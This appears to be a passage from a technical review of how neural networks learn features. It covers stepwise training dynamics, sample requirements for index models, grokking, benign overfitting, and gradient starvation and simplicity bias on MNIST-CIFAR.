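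Whether training follows these paths depends on differences in speed, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham analysed for two-layer networks. In linear networks, the speeds differ between directions because the data contain components of different strengths. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, including a simplified form of self-attention, the random initial weights make some units grow faster than others. For example, a unit that starts at $v_0$ and follows $dv/dt=v^2$ grows as $v(t)=1/(1/v_0-t)$. If two such units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the larger reaches 1 at $t=499$, when the smaller has only reached about 0.002.

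The predictions from the two mechanisms differ, and simulations confirmed them. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because the largest initial values lie closer together when there are more random draws. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect. Giving all components equal strength removed the intermediate plateaus from linear networks but not from self-attention. Large random initial weights generally prevent stages in any of these architectures. Tanh networks probably don't follow the pattern either, because although their weights line up early in training, no path of the kind described then keeps them effectively narrow.

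### How a neuron finds its feature

Alternating Gradient Flows, a theory by Kunin and colleagues, predicts which feature each new unit will detect as a two-layer network with very small initial weights adds units one at a time. The theory approximates gradient descent with a procedure that alternates between two phases. It divides the neurons into active ones, which shape the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero.

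In the idle phase, the active neurons have done what they can and the loss is flat. What the network still gets wrong is the residual, $r(x)=y(x)-f_{\text{active}}(x)$. Each dormant neuron has a utility, the average over the data of its own output multiplied by the residual:

$$U(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f_\theta(x)\cdot r(x)\big].$$

Gradient descent turns the neuron's weight vector towards directions of higher utility and lengthens it at a rate proportional to the utility. A weight vector of size 0.001 turns about a thousand times faster than it lengthens. The neuron therefore lines up with a useful feature long before its output is large enough to affect the loss. Dormant neurons don't influence each other during this phase, because none of them changes the residual noticeably.

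The growth phase begins when the first dormant neuron reaches a size of about 1 and becomes active. All active neurons then reduce the loss together until they can reduce it no further, which produces the sharp drop. The residual no longer contains the new feature, so the remaining dormant neurons have a different utility to increase, and the next idle phase begins. The procedure ends when no dormant neurons are left or the loss has reached a local minimum. An active neuron can also shrink back and become dormant again.

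For the linear network, this reproduces the exact solution. The highest available utility is half the strength of the strongest component not yet learned, so the network learns stronger components first, and $u$ initially grows like $e^{2st}$. In a simplified transformer that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input, the attention heads learn the directions of the input data one at a time, starting with the direction of greatest variance.

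The most detailed new result concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 20-hour clock, for example, $15+8=3$. Kunin and colleagues encode each number by rotating a fixed list of 20 values by that many places. Any such list is a sum of waves of different frequencies. They proved that in a two-layer network with the nonlinearity $z^2$, the directions of highest utility are pure waves at the list's largest-amplitude frequency. Once the network has learned that frequency, the utility for the remaining neurons has the same form with that frequency removed, so the network learns frequencies in order of decreasing amplitude.

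The test used 18 neurons and a list that was the sum of three waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and amplitudes 10, 5 and 2.5. The predicted loss after each stage is the sum of the squared amplitudes not yet learned, divided by 20, so it falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and then to 0. Gradient descent closely followed the theory, and the neurons split into groups with one frequency each. In the more common encoding, where one entry of the list is 1 and the others are 0, all frequencies have the same amplitude, so amplitude does not predict the order in which they are learned.

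The experiment explains which features appear, but it cannot measure generalisation because the network trained on all 400 pairs of numbers. Kunin and colleagues proved that their procedure matches gradient descent only for diagonal linear networks, in which every input has its own pair of weights, and only as the initial weights shrink to zero. Loss curves often look smooth in practice, but Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve may consist of many small drops, which would be hard to distinguish from gradual learning.

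### Frequency and depth

An older description of the order is spectral bias, in which networks tend to fit the parts of a function that vary slowly with the input (low frequencies) before those that vary quickly. Simon and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Rahaman and colleagues as one of several in which nonlinear networks often learned simpler functions first. Spectral bias can occur without feature learning. In a lazy network, the error along each eigenvector of the NTK shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue, so the network learns low frequencies first whenever they have larger eigenvalues. Networks that do learn features don't always learn low frequencies first. In the modular-addition test, the lowest frequency also had the largest amplitude, but the theorem orders frequencies by amplitude alone, so the network would have learned frequency 5 first if its amplitude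 had been the largest.

Most of these results are for two layers or for linear networks. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to deep networks with smooth nonlinearities and a single output, though only for the first plateau. They give the first $r$ layers initial weights of size $\epsilon$ and the remaining layers weights of ordinary size. The length of the plateau is then proportional to

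$$\frac1\Gamma\ \ (r=1),\qquad \frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{\Gamma}\ \ (r=2),\qquad \frac{\epsilon^{-(r-2)}}{\Gamma}\ \ (r\ge3),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the length of the vector $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, the average of the input multiplied by the target. Shrinking $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau about 1.5 times as long with two small layers, 10 times with three and 100 times with four. The total number of layers affects only the constant in front. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, $\Gamma$ computed from the training set predicted the length of the plateau well after they had fixed that constant from one measurement.

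They also found an exception to learning one feature at a time. When the target contains several nonlinear features, the network leaves the first saddle having learned a little of each, in proportions set by the target and the correlations among the inputs. Linear theory makes this less surprising, because with one output $\Sigma$ is a single row and has only one component. If two features contribute to $\Gamma$ in nearly opposite directions, their contributions almost cancel and the plateau becomes much longer. The theory does not describe how the network later separates the features.

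### When this order helps generalisation

Learning strong components first helps if the strong components are real and the weak ones are noise. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, worked this out for linear networks whose training targets come from a few true components plus random noise. Take a large network with equally many inputs and outputs, trained on as many examples as it has inputs, and scale the noise so that noise alone produces components with strengths between 0 and 2. Their formulas then give the following values, with $u_0=0.001$ as before:

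| True strength | Strength in the noisy data | Agreement with the true patterns | Half-learned at | Squared test error if absent | Squared test error if fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 16 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 1.77 | 2.25 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.90 | 0.64 | 4.6 |

The strongest noise components also have strength 2 and are half-learned at 1.90. Between about $t=1$ and $t=1.9$, the network has learned the component of strength 4 and very little noise. If that is the only true component and there are 100 outputs, the squared test error is 16 before training, about 2.3 at $t=1.4$, and 100 if training continues until the network has fitted all the noise. This also helps explain why networks fit true labels somewhat faster than random ones, since random labels produce no components stronger than the noise.

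Small initial weights help in another way, which Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derived for a single linear layer. Their inputs are not whitened, so the order comes from the inputs themselves. The network learns a direction at a rate $\lambda$ that measures how much the training inputs vary along it, and the expected squared error in the weight for that direction is

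$$(\sigma_w^2+\sigma_0^2)\,e^{-2\lambda t}+\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\lambda}\,\big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big)^2.$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$, $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ are the variances of the true weights, the initial weights and the noise. If the inputs do not vary along some direction, $\lambda$ is 0 and the weight along that direction never changes. Its random initial value remains in the trained network and adds $\sigma_0^2$ to the error.

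The formula also shows why the directions learned last do the most harm. Let $\sigma_w^2=1$, $\sigma_\epsilon^2=0.2$ and $\sigma_0^2=0$. At $t=4$, the error is 0.19 for a direction with $\lambda=1$ and 0.67 for one with $\lambda=0.1$. If training continues indefinitely, these errors become 0.2 and 2, so the weak direction ends up with more error than the 1 it would have if the network had never learned it. Advani and Saxe found that this overtraining is most severe when the number of examples equals the number of weights. Making the network smaller or larger reduces it, and their simulations of nonlinear networks showed the same pattern.

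Stopping training early does not help when the useful component is weak. In Lampinen and Ganguli's model, a component of strength 1.5 is half-learned at time 1.77 and the strongest noise component at 1.90, so no stopping time keeps one and excludes the other. The directions of the noisy data's components contain no information about a component of strength 0.8, so stopping earlier or later cannot recover it. Simon and colleagues accordingly describe the benefit of this learning order for generalisation as a hypothesis.

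Even without noise, a feature's strength in the training data is a poor guide to its usefulness if the task depends on a fine distinction. In the cat and dog example, a network that stops training at $t=2$ has removed 95% of its loss but still can't tell the two animals apart. Longer training would fix this, but it does not always add a missing feature. If the network already predicts every training label exactly from wheels, the residual is zero, so there is no gradient to align the dormant neurons with headlights.

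## How much data does it take to learn a real feature?

A useful feature can be too weak to stand out from the noise, as the component of strength 0.8 was in Lampinen and Ganguli's model. More training examples would reduce the noise. Theorists have worked out how many examples a network needs to learn a feature, mostly in a setting where only the labels provide information about it.

### One hidden direction

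In a single-index model, the label depends on the input through one direction only:

$$y=h(\theta\cdot x).$$

The input $x$ consists of $d$ independent random numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The unknown vector $\theta$ has length 1 and represents the feature, not the network's weights. The function $h$ takes a single number. The inputs are distributed the same way in every direction, so a network can find $\theta$ only through its effect on the label $y$. The overlap $m=w\cdot\theta$ measures how closely a neuron's weight vector $w$, also of length 1, aligns with the feature. A random start gives an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.03 for $d=1{,}000$.

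The difficulty depends on $h$, which can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first three after the constant are $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$, and they are uncorrelated when $z$ is Gaussian. The information exponent $k$ is the lowest degree among the polynomials in the sum, not counting the constant. It is 2 for $h(z)=z^2$ and 3 for $h(z)=z^3-3z$, but 1 for $h(z)=z^3$, because $z^3=(z^3-3z)+3z$ includes a multiple of $z$.

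A Hermite polynomial of degree $j$ in $w\cdot x$ has correlation $m^j$ with the same polynomial in $\theta\cdot x$. While $m$ is small, the term of lowest degree, $k$, dominates, and the gradient's pull towards $\theta$ is proportional to $m^{k-1}$. This pull is at full strength from the start when $k=1$, but begins at a thousandth of that when $k=3$ and $d=1{,}000$.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, derived the consequences for one-pass SGD, which uses each example once. The number of examples it needs grows like

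$$d\ \ (k=1),\qquad d\ln d\ \ (k=2),\qquad d^{\,k-1}\ \ (k\ge3).$$

A rough calculation gives the last case. Each step of size $\eta$ changes the overlap $m$ by about $\eta\,m^{k-1}$, so it takes about $d^{(k-2)/2}/\eta$ steps to leave the starting region. The randomness of individual examples moves the overlap by about $\eta\sqrt n$ in $n$ steps, and this has to stay below $1/\sqrt d$. The largest safe step size is therefore $1/\sqrt{nd}$, and substituting it into the number of steps gives $n\approx d^{k-1}$.

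These numbers are lower bounds, and for $k\ge2$ the guarantees of success require more examples by logarithmic factors. The initial search uses almost all the data. Once the overlap reaches a fixed size, about $d$ further examples are enough, which is roughly a thousandth of the total for $k=3$ and $d=1{,}000$. Ben Arous and colleagues kept the weight vector at length 1 and the learning rate small, but *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) gives a lower bound of about the same size for ordinary SGD.

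### Why using the data twice helps

Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, lowered the sample requirement from $d^{k-1}$ to $d^{k/2}$ by running one-pass SGD on a smoothed version of the loss. This matches a known lower bound for algorithms that learn about the labels only by correlating them with functions of the input. The gradient of the squared loss uses the labels only in this way, so researchers often assumed the bound applied to SGD in general.

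The bound does not apply when SGD uses the same example twice. Suppose a neuron with output $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ starts at $w=0$. Leaving out a part of the gradient that doesn't involve the label, the first step gives $w=\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x$. A second step on the same example adds

$$\eta\,y\,\sigma'\big(\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|^2\,y\big)\,x.$$

The label now appears inside a nonlinear function, so the update contains terms with $y^2$, $y^3$ and higher powers. For $y=z^3-3z$ with $z=\theta\cdot x$, the average of $y\,x$ is zero and so gives no information about $\theta$, but the average of $y^3x$ is $324\,\theta$, which points in the direction of the feature.

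The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. For polynomials it is 2 if $h$ is even and 1 otherwise, as *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proved that a two-layer network trained with reused data can learn any polynomial $h$ from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. No method can do much better, since $\theta$ consists of $d$ unknown numbers.

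The table compares these results for $d=1{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The kernel column covers every method whose fixed similarity measure treats all directions alike, including networks in the lazy regime. These methods need about $d^q$ examples for a polynomial of degree $q$.

| $h(z)$ | $k$ | Fixed kernel | One-pass SGD | Smoothed loss | Reused data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
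| $z^3$ | 1 | $10^9$ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $z^2$ | 2 | $10^6$ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | $10^9$ | $10^6$ | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | $10^{12}$ | $10^9$ | $10^6$ | 1,000 |

Lee and colleagues also trained a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on $z^3-3z$. With repeated steps on one fixed training set, it reached a low test error using a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. One-pass SGD failed to find even the rough direction with on the order of $d^2$ examples. The theorem covers a more artificial procedure that trains the layers one after the other, uses each batch exactly twice and relies on specially chosen nonlinearities. The theorem's constant also grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree.

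Step size matters too. Since $\|x\|^2$ is about $d$, the nonlinear terms in the second step are noticeable only if $\eta$ is not much smaller than $1/d$. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) likewise finds that the learning rate can determine which of the two exponents applies.

### When one feature reveals the next

In a multi-index model, the label depends on several hidden directions, and a network that has found one may find the others more easily. Take

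$$y=z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3,\qquad z_i=\theta_i\cdot x,$$

with the three directions at right angles. The average of $y\,x$ is $\theta_1$, so the first feature is visible immediately. A neuron that has learned it can supply the factor $z_1$, and the average of $y\,z_1x$ is $\theta_2$. With both factors available, the average of $y\,z_1z_2\,x$ is $\theta_2+\theta_3$, which reveals the third. If the label were $z_1z_2z_3$ alone, all the averages with fewer than two extra factors would be zero, and the network would have to find three directions at once.

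The first function has the staircase property because each term adds one new direction to those already used. The leap of a function is the largest number of new directions that a network must learn at once, which is 1 for the staircase and 3 for the product. The leap extends the information exponent to functions of several directions. Paren (2026) recounts in *Sometimes less is more* that Abbe and colleagues proved the staircase property is necessary and nearly sufficient for SGD to learn functions of a few inputs with a two-layer network. Their later work on leaps connects this result to the saddle points where the loss stalls.

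The lowest-degree term can also provide only partial information about the directions. In $z_1^2+z_2^2$, any two perpendicular directions in the same plane give the same function, so this term identifies the plane but not $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Higher-degree terms can then be used to find $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ within the plane, where the search is much easier. For targets of this kind, *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) derives a data requirement that grows only linearly with $d$.

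### A threshold for two-layer networks

A requirement "of order $d$" could mean $d/2$ examples or $100d$. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) determined the constant for a class of two-layer networks. They worked in the proportional limit, where the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ go to infinity with the ratio $\delta=n/d$ fixed. Gradient descent trains only the first layer and uses the whole training set at every step.

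Montanari and Wang divide the hidden directions into easy and hard ones. A direction is hard if the input along it still averages zero once the label and the input along all the other hidden directions are known. With $y=z^2$, for example, $z$ and $-z$ give the same label, so the sign of $z$ can't be worked out from the label. If $y$ depends on $z_1$ and $z_2$ but doesn't change when they are swapped, the direction $\theta_1+\theta_2$ is generally easy and $\theta_1-\theta_2$ is hard. Earlier work had shown that a network can learn easy directions within a fixed number of steps, however large $d$ is. Montanari and Wang proved that the weights stay nearly perpendicular to the hard directions for any fixed number of steps.

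What happens next depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves around the current weights. The simplest case is one neuron with very small initial weights, the squared loss and $y=z^2$. If the nonlinearity is quadratic near zero, the Hessian at the start is proportional to

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_ix_i^{\top}.$$

With unlimited data, this matrix would have the eigenvalue $-3$ for the direction $\theta$ and $-1$ for all the others, so the loss would fall most steeply along the feature. With limited data, random errors spread the other eigenvalues over a broad band that can hide the one for $\theta$. The band narrows as $\delta$ grows. At a critical ratio, one negative eigenvalue separates from the band, and its direction overlaps with $\theta$. Gradient descent can then descend along this direction, and the overlap with $\theta$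 grows exponentially.

For $y=z^2$, Montanari and Wang calculated a threshold of about 6.0 examples per dimension for a single neuron with the GeLU nonlinearity, a smooth variant of the ReLU. The threshold was about 3.6 for a nonlinearity that is close to $z^2$ near zero. The best known efficient algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per dimension. With $d=1{,}000$, the three methods need about 6,000, 3,600 and 500 examples. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, the success rate jumped from near zero to near one close to the predicted thresholds.

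The gap arises because the loss and the nonlinearity set each example's weight in the Hessian, while the best algorithm uses weights picked to make $\theta$ stand out. Starting the GeLU neuron from that algorithm's answer cut the data it needed to about a fifth. The first ten steps of training, during which the neuron can only fit noise, raise its calculated threshold from 4.35 to 5.85.

The proof covers the Hessian after any fixed number of steps. Simulations support the conjecture that the Hessian's change determines whether gradient descent eventually finds the hard directions, but this has not been proved. The theory also applies only to a single neuron or a very wide network, and the cases in between remain open.

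### Features built from other features

A similar matrix appears in a theory of deeper networks. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, replace gradient descent with an explicit calculation for each layer. They compute

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,u_iu_i^{\top},$$

where $u_i$ lists the activations of the previous layer on example $i$. The layer retains the directions whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, usually along with the one direction that correlates most with the label. Random weights and a nonlinearity then turn the result into the input for the next layer. The procedure approximates gradient descent when each layer starts with much smaller weights than the one before.

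A feature $\varphi$ becomes learnable when the average of $y\,\varphi(x)^2$ exceeds a noise floor that shrinks like $\sqrt{D/n}$, where $D$ is the effective number of directions still available in the current layer.

Dandi and colleagues test the criterion on a target with two levels. The first level consists of $\sqrt d$ hidden features, each a quadratic function of the input. The second is a quadratic function of those features, and the label depends on it. A fixed kernel needs at least about $d^4$ examples to do better than guessing. The layered procedure needs about $d^{2.5}$, because it solves two quadratic problems in turn. For $d=100$, the layered procedure needs about 100,000 examples and the kernel about 100 million or more. Depth helps here only because the first level detectably affects the label before the network has found the second.

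They also applied the procedure to CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, comparing the directions found from small samples with those found from 60,000 images. Individual directions became reliable close to the predicted sample sizes, which confirms the criterion for the procedure's own features. The evidence about networks trained by gradient descent is less direct. Their features moved towards the procedure's early in training, but the clear layer-by-layer progression appeared only when the layers were trained one at a time.

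### Grokking as late feature learning

Sometimes a network's test error stays high long after its training error has fallen, then drops suddenly, which is known as grokking. Researchers first reported it in 2022 for small algorithmic tasks. Montanari and Wang reproduced a version of it with one GeLU neuron and the target $y=z^2$, using 87,500 examples in 5,000 dimensions, or 17.5 per dimension. At first the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value. After about 80 steps the weight vector aligned with $\theta$, and both losses settled at about 0.6. They could not reach zero because a single GeLU neuron is nearly flat for negative inputs and cannot compute $z^2$.

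A second set of runs, with a smaller learning rate, shows how the delay depends on the amount of data:

| Examples per dimension | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | The overlap with $\theta$ stayed near zero |
| 10 | The neuron found $\theta$ after about 300 steps |
| 15 | It found $\theta$ after about 100 steps |
| 50 | It found $\theta$ quickly, and the gap between training and test loss was negligible |

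Just above the threshold, the informative eigenvalue has barely separated from the others, so the escape is slow. With much more data, the neuron overfits very little, so there is no large gap to close.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* offers a related explanation, in which a network first fits the data with its initial features and learns better ones later. Both accounts attribute the late fall in test error to late feature learning. In Montanari and Wang's experiment, the delay comes from a direction that is hard to learn, but no one has yet shown that the same change in the Hessian occurs in the original algorithmic tasks.

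### Learning the signal or memorising the noise

A network can also reduce its training loss by memorising details unique to each example. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen, Belkin and Gu, 2022) analyses how this competes with learning the real feature. Each artificial image has two patches. One contains a pattern $\mu$ multiplied by the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The other contains random noise $\xi_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of its $d$ entries, so its length is about $\sigma\sqrt d$. The network's nonlinearity is $z^q$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise, with $q>2$.

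Leaving out constants, a neuron's responses to the signal and to the noise in example $i$ initially grow at the rates

$$\frac{d(w\cdot\mu)}{dt}=\|\mu\|^2\,(w\cdot\mu)^{q-1},\qquad \frac{d(w\cdot\xi_i)}{dt}=\frac{\sigma^2d}{n}\,(w\cdot\xi_i)^{q-1}.$$

The factor $1/n$ appears because every example contains the signal, while each noise patch occurs only once. Both responses start small and accelerate, so whichever takes off first fits the training data and leaves little gradient for the other. Starting from random weights, the signal wins if

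$$n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q>1,\qquad \mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt d},$$

again without constants and logarithmic factors. With $q=3$, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 requires about 1,000 examples, and halving the ratio raises this to 8,000. Cao and colleagues proved that the test loss becomes small when the condition holds with room to spare. In the opposite case the network fits its training set just as well, but its test loss stays above a fixed value.

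Kou, Chen, Chen and Gu refined the result in 2023 for the ordinary ReLU, where the responses do not accelerate in this way. The network then learns the signal and memorises the noise at the same time, so the question is whether the memorised noise spoils predictions on new images. Suppose the weight vector is the sum of the training inputs multiplied by their labels. Its response to the signal is $n\|\mu\|^2$, while the noise in a new image produces a random response of about $\sqrt{nd}\,\sigma^2$. The signal dominates if

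$$\frac{n\,\|\mu\|^4}{\sigma^4d}=n\,d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$$

is large, which is the condition in their theorem. With $d=10{,}000$, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 and only 100 examples, the expression equals 100, so the signal is ten times as strong as the noise in a new image. The network has memorised the noise in every training image and still classifies new ones correctly. Memorisation therefore does not by itself imply poor generalisation, because memorised noise matters only if it resembles the noise in new data.

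### What Gaussian inputs leave out

The information exponent depends on exact cancellations that are unlikely in real data. If the average of $\theta\cdot x$ is 0.5 instead of 0, the target $z^3-3z$ gains a linear term with coefficient 0.75, and its information exponent drops from 3 to 1. Paren cites a similar result for parities, which are labels that depend on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Parities are hard to learn from uniformly random bits, but gradient descent can learn them from some non-uniform inputs.

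A small change to $h$ can have the same effect. The function $z^3-2.9z$ also has an information exponent of 1, but the coefficient of its linear term is only 0.1. The average of $y\,x$ then needs about $600d$ examples before its signal is as large as its noise. For $d=1{,}000$ that is 600,000 examples, not far below $d^2$, which is one million. The exponents describe how the number of examples needed grows with $d$, but at a fixed $d$ the coefficients may matter just as much.

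The amount of training matters as well. Paren trained small transformers on parities for a fixed number of steps and found that adding distinct examples could lower the final accuracy. Training accuracy was low too, so the networks had learned more slowly rather than overfitted. The effect shrank when the number of steps grew with the training set, but did not disappear. Simple fully connected networks improved steadily with more data.

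Photographs also contain structure that a network could detect without labels, such as wheels that recur across many pictures. Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions contain no trace of $\theta$. Montanari and Wang list structured inputs as an open problem, and Simon and colleagues note that real data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

Index models also have no redundant features. In a single-index model, $\theta$ is the only feature that predicts the label, so a network that fails to learn it makes errors that more data and training can correct. With multi-view data, such as the photographs of cars, the network may learn only one feature even when the training set is large enough to make every feature detectable.

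## Why does a network ignore some useful features?

A network can stop learning long before it has learned every useful feature in its training data, because the gradient from an example shrinks as the network classifies that example correctly and confidently. Once a single feature is enough to classify the whole training set this way, little gradient remains for learning the others. Simplicity bias is the broader tendency of trained networks to learn simple features first, or to learn only those.

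### How a strong feature starves a weak one

Suppose that every input in one class carries two features with strengths 3 and 1, and that every input in the other class carries them with strengths −3 and −1. A linear classifier has weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, both starting at zero. Its margin, the logit with the sign chosen so that positive means correct, is $m=3w_1+w_2$ on every example. The cross-entropy loss for two classes is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, so gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

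$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=\frac{3}{1+e^{m}},\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The weights on the two features grow in the ratio 3 to 1. The stronger feature is also three times as large in the input, so it contributes nine tenths of the logit.

Both rates contain the factor $1/(1+e^m)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 at a margin of 5. The margin reaches 5 at $t=15$ but doesn't reach 10 until about $t=2{,}200$. If the weak feature were the only one, it would keep its gradient for much longer:

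| Classifier | Logit from strong feature | Logit from weak feature | Probability of the right class if the strong feature is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, both features, stopped at margin 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Linear, weak feature only, same training time | – | 2.6 | 93% |
| Two layers, both features, stopped at margin 5 | 4.99 | 0.01 | 50% |

The last row is for a two-layer network that gives each feature its own input weight and output weight, whose product starts at 0.001. The weights on stronger features grow exponentially faster, so the weak feature's weights have barely grown when the gradient fades. The network therefore in effect ignores the weak feature, which the linear classifier only underuses.

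Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this mechanism into a theorem. They assume a network in the lazy regime, two classes, and the cross-entropy loss with weight decay. Their starting point is a matrix with one row per training example, which holds the gradient of the network's output multiplied by the label, $+1$ or $-1$. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into features, each with a strength $s_j$ and a list of how much it counts in each example. The response $z_j$ measures how far the trained network's outputs use feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the final response to $j$:

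$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0.$$

The theorem covers two features that appear in separate examples, apart from a small overlap $\delta$. If feature 1 is stronger, learning it limits how much the network learns feature 2.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be small. For example, raising the strong feature's strength from 2 to 3 lowers the response to a weak feature of strength 1 only from 1.44 to 1.41, when there is one example for each feature and the overlap and weight decay are both 0.1. The definition also requires features that vary separately. In the example with strengths 3 and 1, the two patterns always occur in the same proportion, so the decomposition would count them as a single feature.

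A small experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues shows a much larger effect outside the lazy setting. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane, arranged so that only a curved boundary could separate the two classes, and the network learned one. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could narrowly separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal position and learned a boundary very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

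The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits. This removes the coupling between examples from the training equations, and it restored the curved boundary. But it cannot help in the example with strengths 3 and 1, because the penalty's gradient points along the same input and so leaves the ratio of the weights unchanged.

### Digits above photographs

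*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced MNIST-CIFAR, a data set that makes it easy to see which feature a network uses. Each image has a handwritten digit in the top half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the bottom half. Images in one class show a 0 and a car, and images in the other show a 1 and a truck. Either half is enough to determine the label, but the digit is much easier to recognise.

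Shah and colleagues used a randomisation test to find which half of the image a network relies on, because the ordinary test score cannot show this. They replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image and kept the original label. They measured how well the logits still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Four standard image networks scored between 0.50 and 0.54 when the digits were randomised, and 1.00 when the photographs were. Randomising the photographs also left the distribution of the logits essentially unchanged. One of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the networks could have learned them.

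Shah and colleagues also built artificial data to make "simple" precise. They defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A "linear" coordinate needs one piece, while a "slab" coordinate needs more than one because the classes occupy alternating intervals along it. A network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear coordinate, even when there were 249 slab coordinates that each predicted the label perfectly.

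They proved a version of this result for a two-layer ReLU network. In the theorem's data, the linear coordinate equals the label. The slab coordinate is 0 in one class and randomly $+1$ or $-1$ in the other, so its average product with the label is zero and the gradient doesn't lead a neuron to start using it. After a few steps, the weight on the linear coordinate is about $\sqrt d$ times larger than the weight on the slab coordinate, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and the test error is already tiny. The theorem thus explains why the network learns the simple feature first, while every example still contributes to the gradient. Starvation explains why the network doesn't learn the complex feature later.

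Simplicity bias can also raise the error on data from the training distribution. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear coordinate so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, and combined it with 49 slab coordinates that predicted all of them. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six networks, and the best test accuracy was only 94 to 95%. The same networks reached about 100% when trained on the slabs alone. Training accuracy on the combined data was at least 98%, so the networks had memorised most of the exceptions to the simple rule instead of learning a feature that predicted their labels.

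Two standard remedies, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training), made no difference on the artificial data. Ensembles, another standard remedy, also did not help when that data had one simple, noisy feature, because every member relied on it and made the same mistakes. Shah and colleagues did not test ensembles on MNIST-CIFAR, although later accounts sometimes imply that they did.

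The paper tests adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to mislead the network, on MNIST-CIFAR. This training made the networks much more resistant to such changes, but the paper concludes that they still ignored the photographs. The table behind this conclusion appears to contain a labelling error. It lists accuracies of about 50% when the photographs were randomised, which would mean that the networks depended on them. The results support the conclusion only if the digits were randomised instead.

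### Blocking what earlier networks learned

If the digit prevents a network from learning the photograph, the network should learn the photograph once it can no longer use the digit. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested this without specifying which half of the image the network should avoid. The method assumes that a trained network's most important features lie in the strongest singular directions of its weight matrices.

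Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR, took the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix and collected them in a matrix $V$. A new network then started from fresh weights, and every gradient for a weight matrix $W$ was replaced by

$$\nabla W\,(I-VV^{\top}),$$

which removes any change along the stored directions. The same projection applied to the weights themselves. After each round, Yunis added the three strongest directions of the new network to $V$ and started again.

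In the swap tests, Yunis replaced either the digit or the photograph with one from the other class but kept the label. The first networks got nearly every image wrong after the digit swap and almost none wrong after the photograph swap, as a network that relies only on digits would. In later rounds, the error after swapping digits fell below 50%, while the error after swapping photographs rose to more than 60%. Training error stayed near zero in every round.

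The result shows that the architecture and data were adequate for learning the photographs, and that the easier feature had kept the networks from doing so. But accuracy on ordinary validation images fell as the networks came to rely on the harder half. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen activations, gave weaker evidence of this shift to the harder half. It identified the vehicle with 65.1% accuracy from the middle layers of five early networks and 69.3% from those of five late ones, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points for the late networks.

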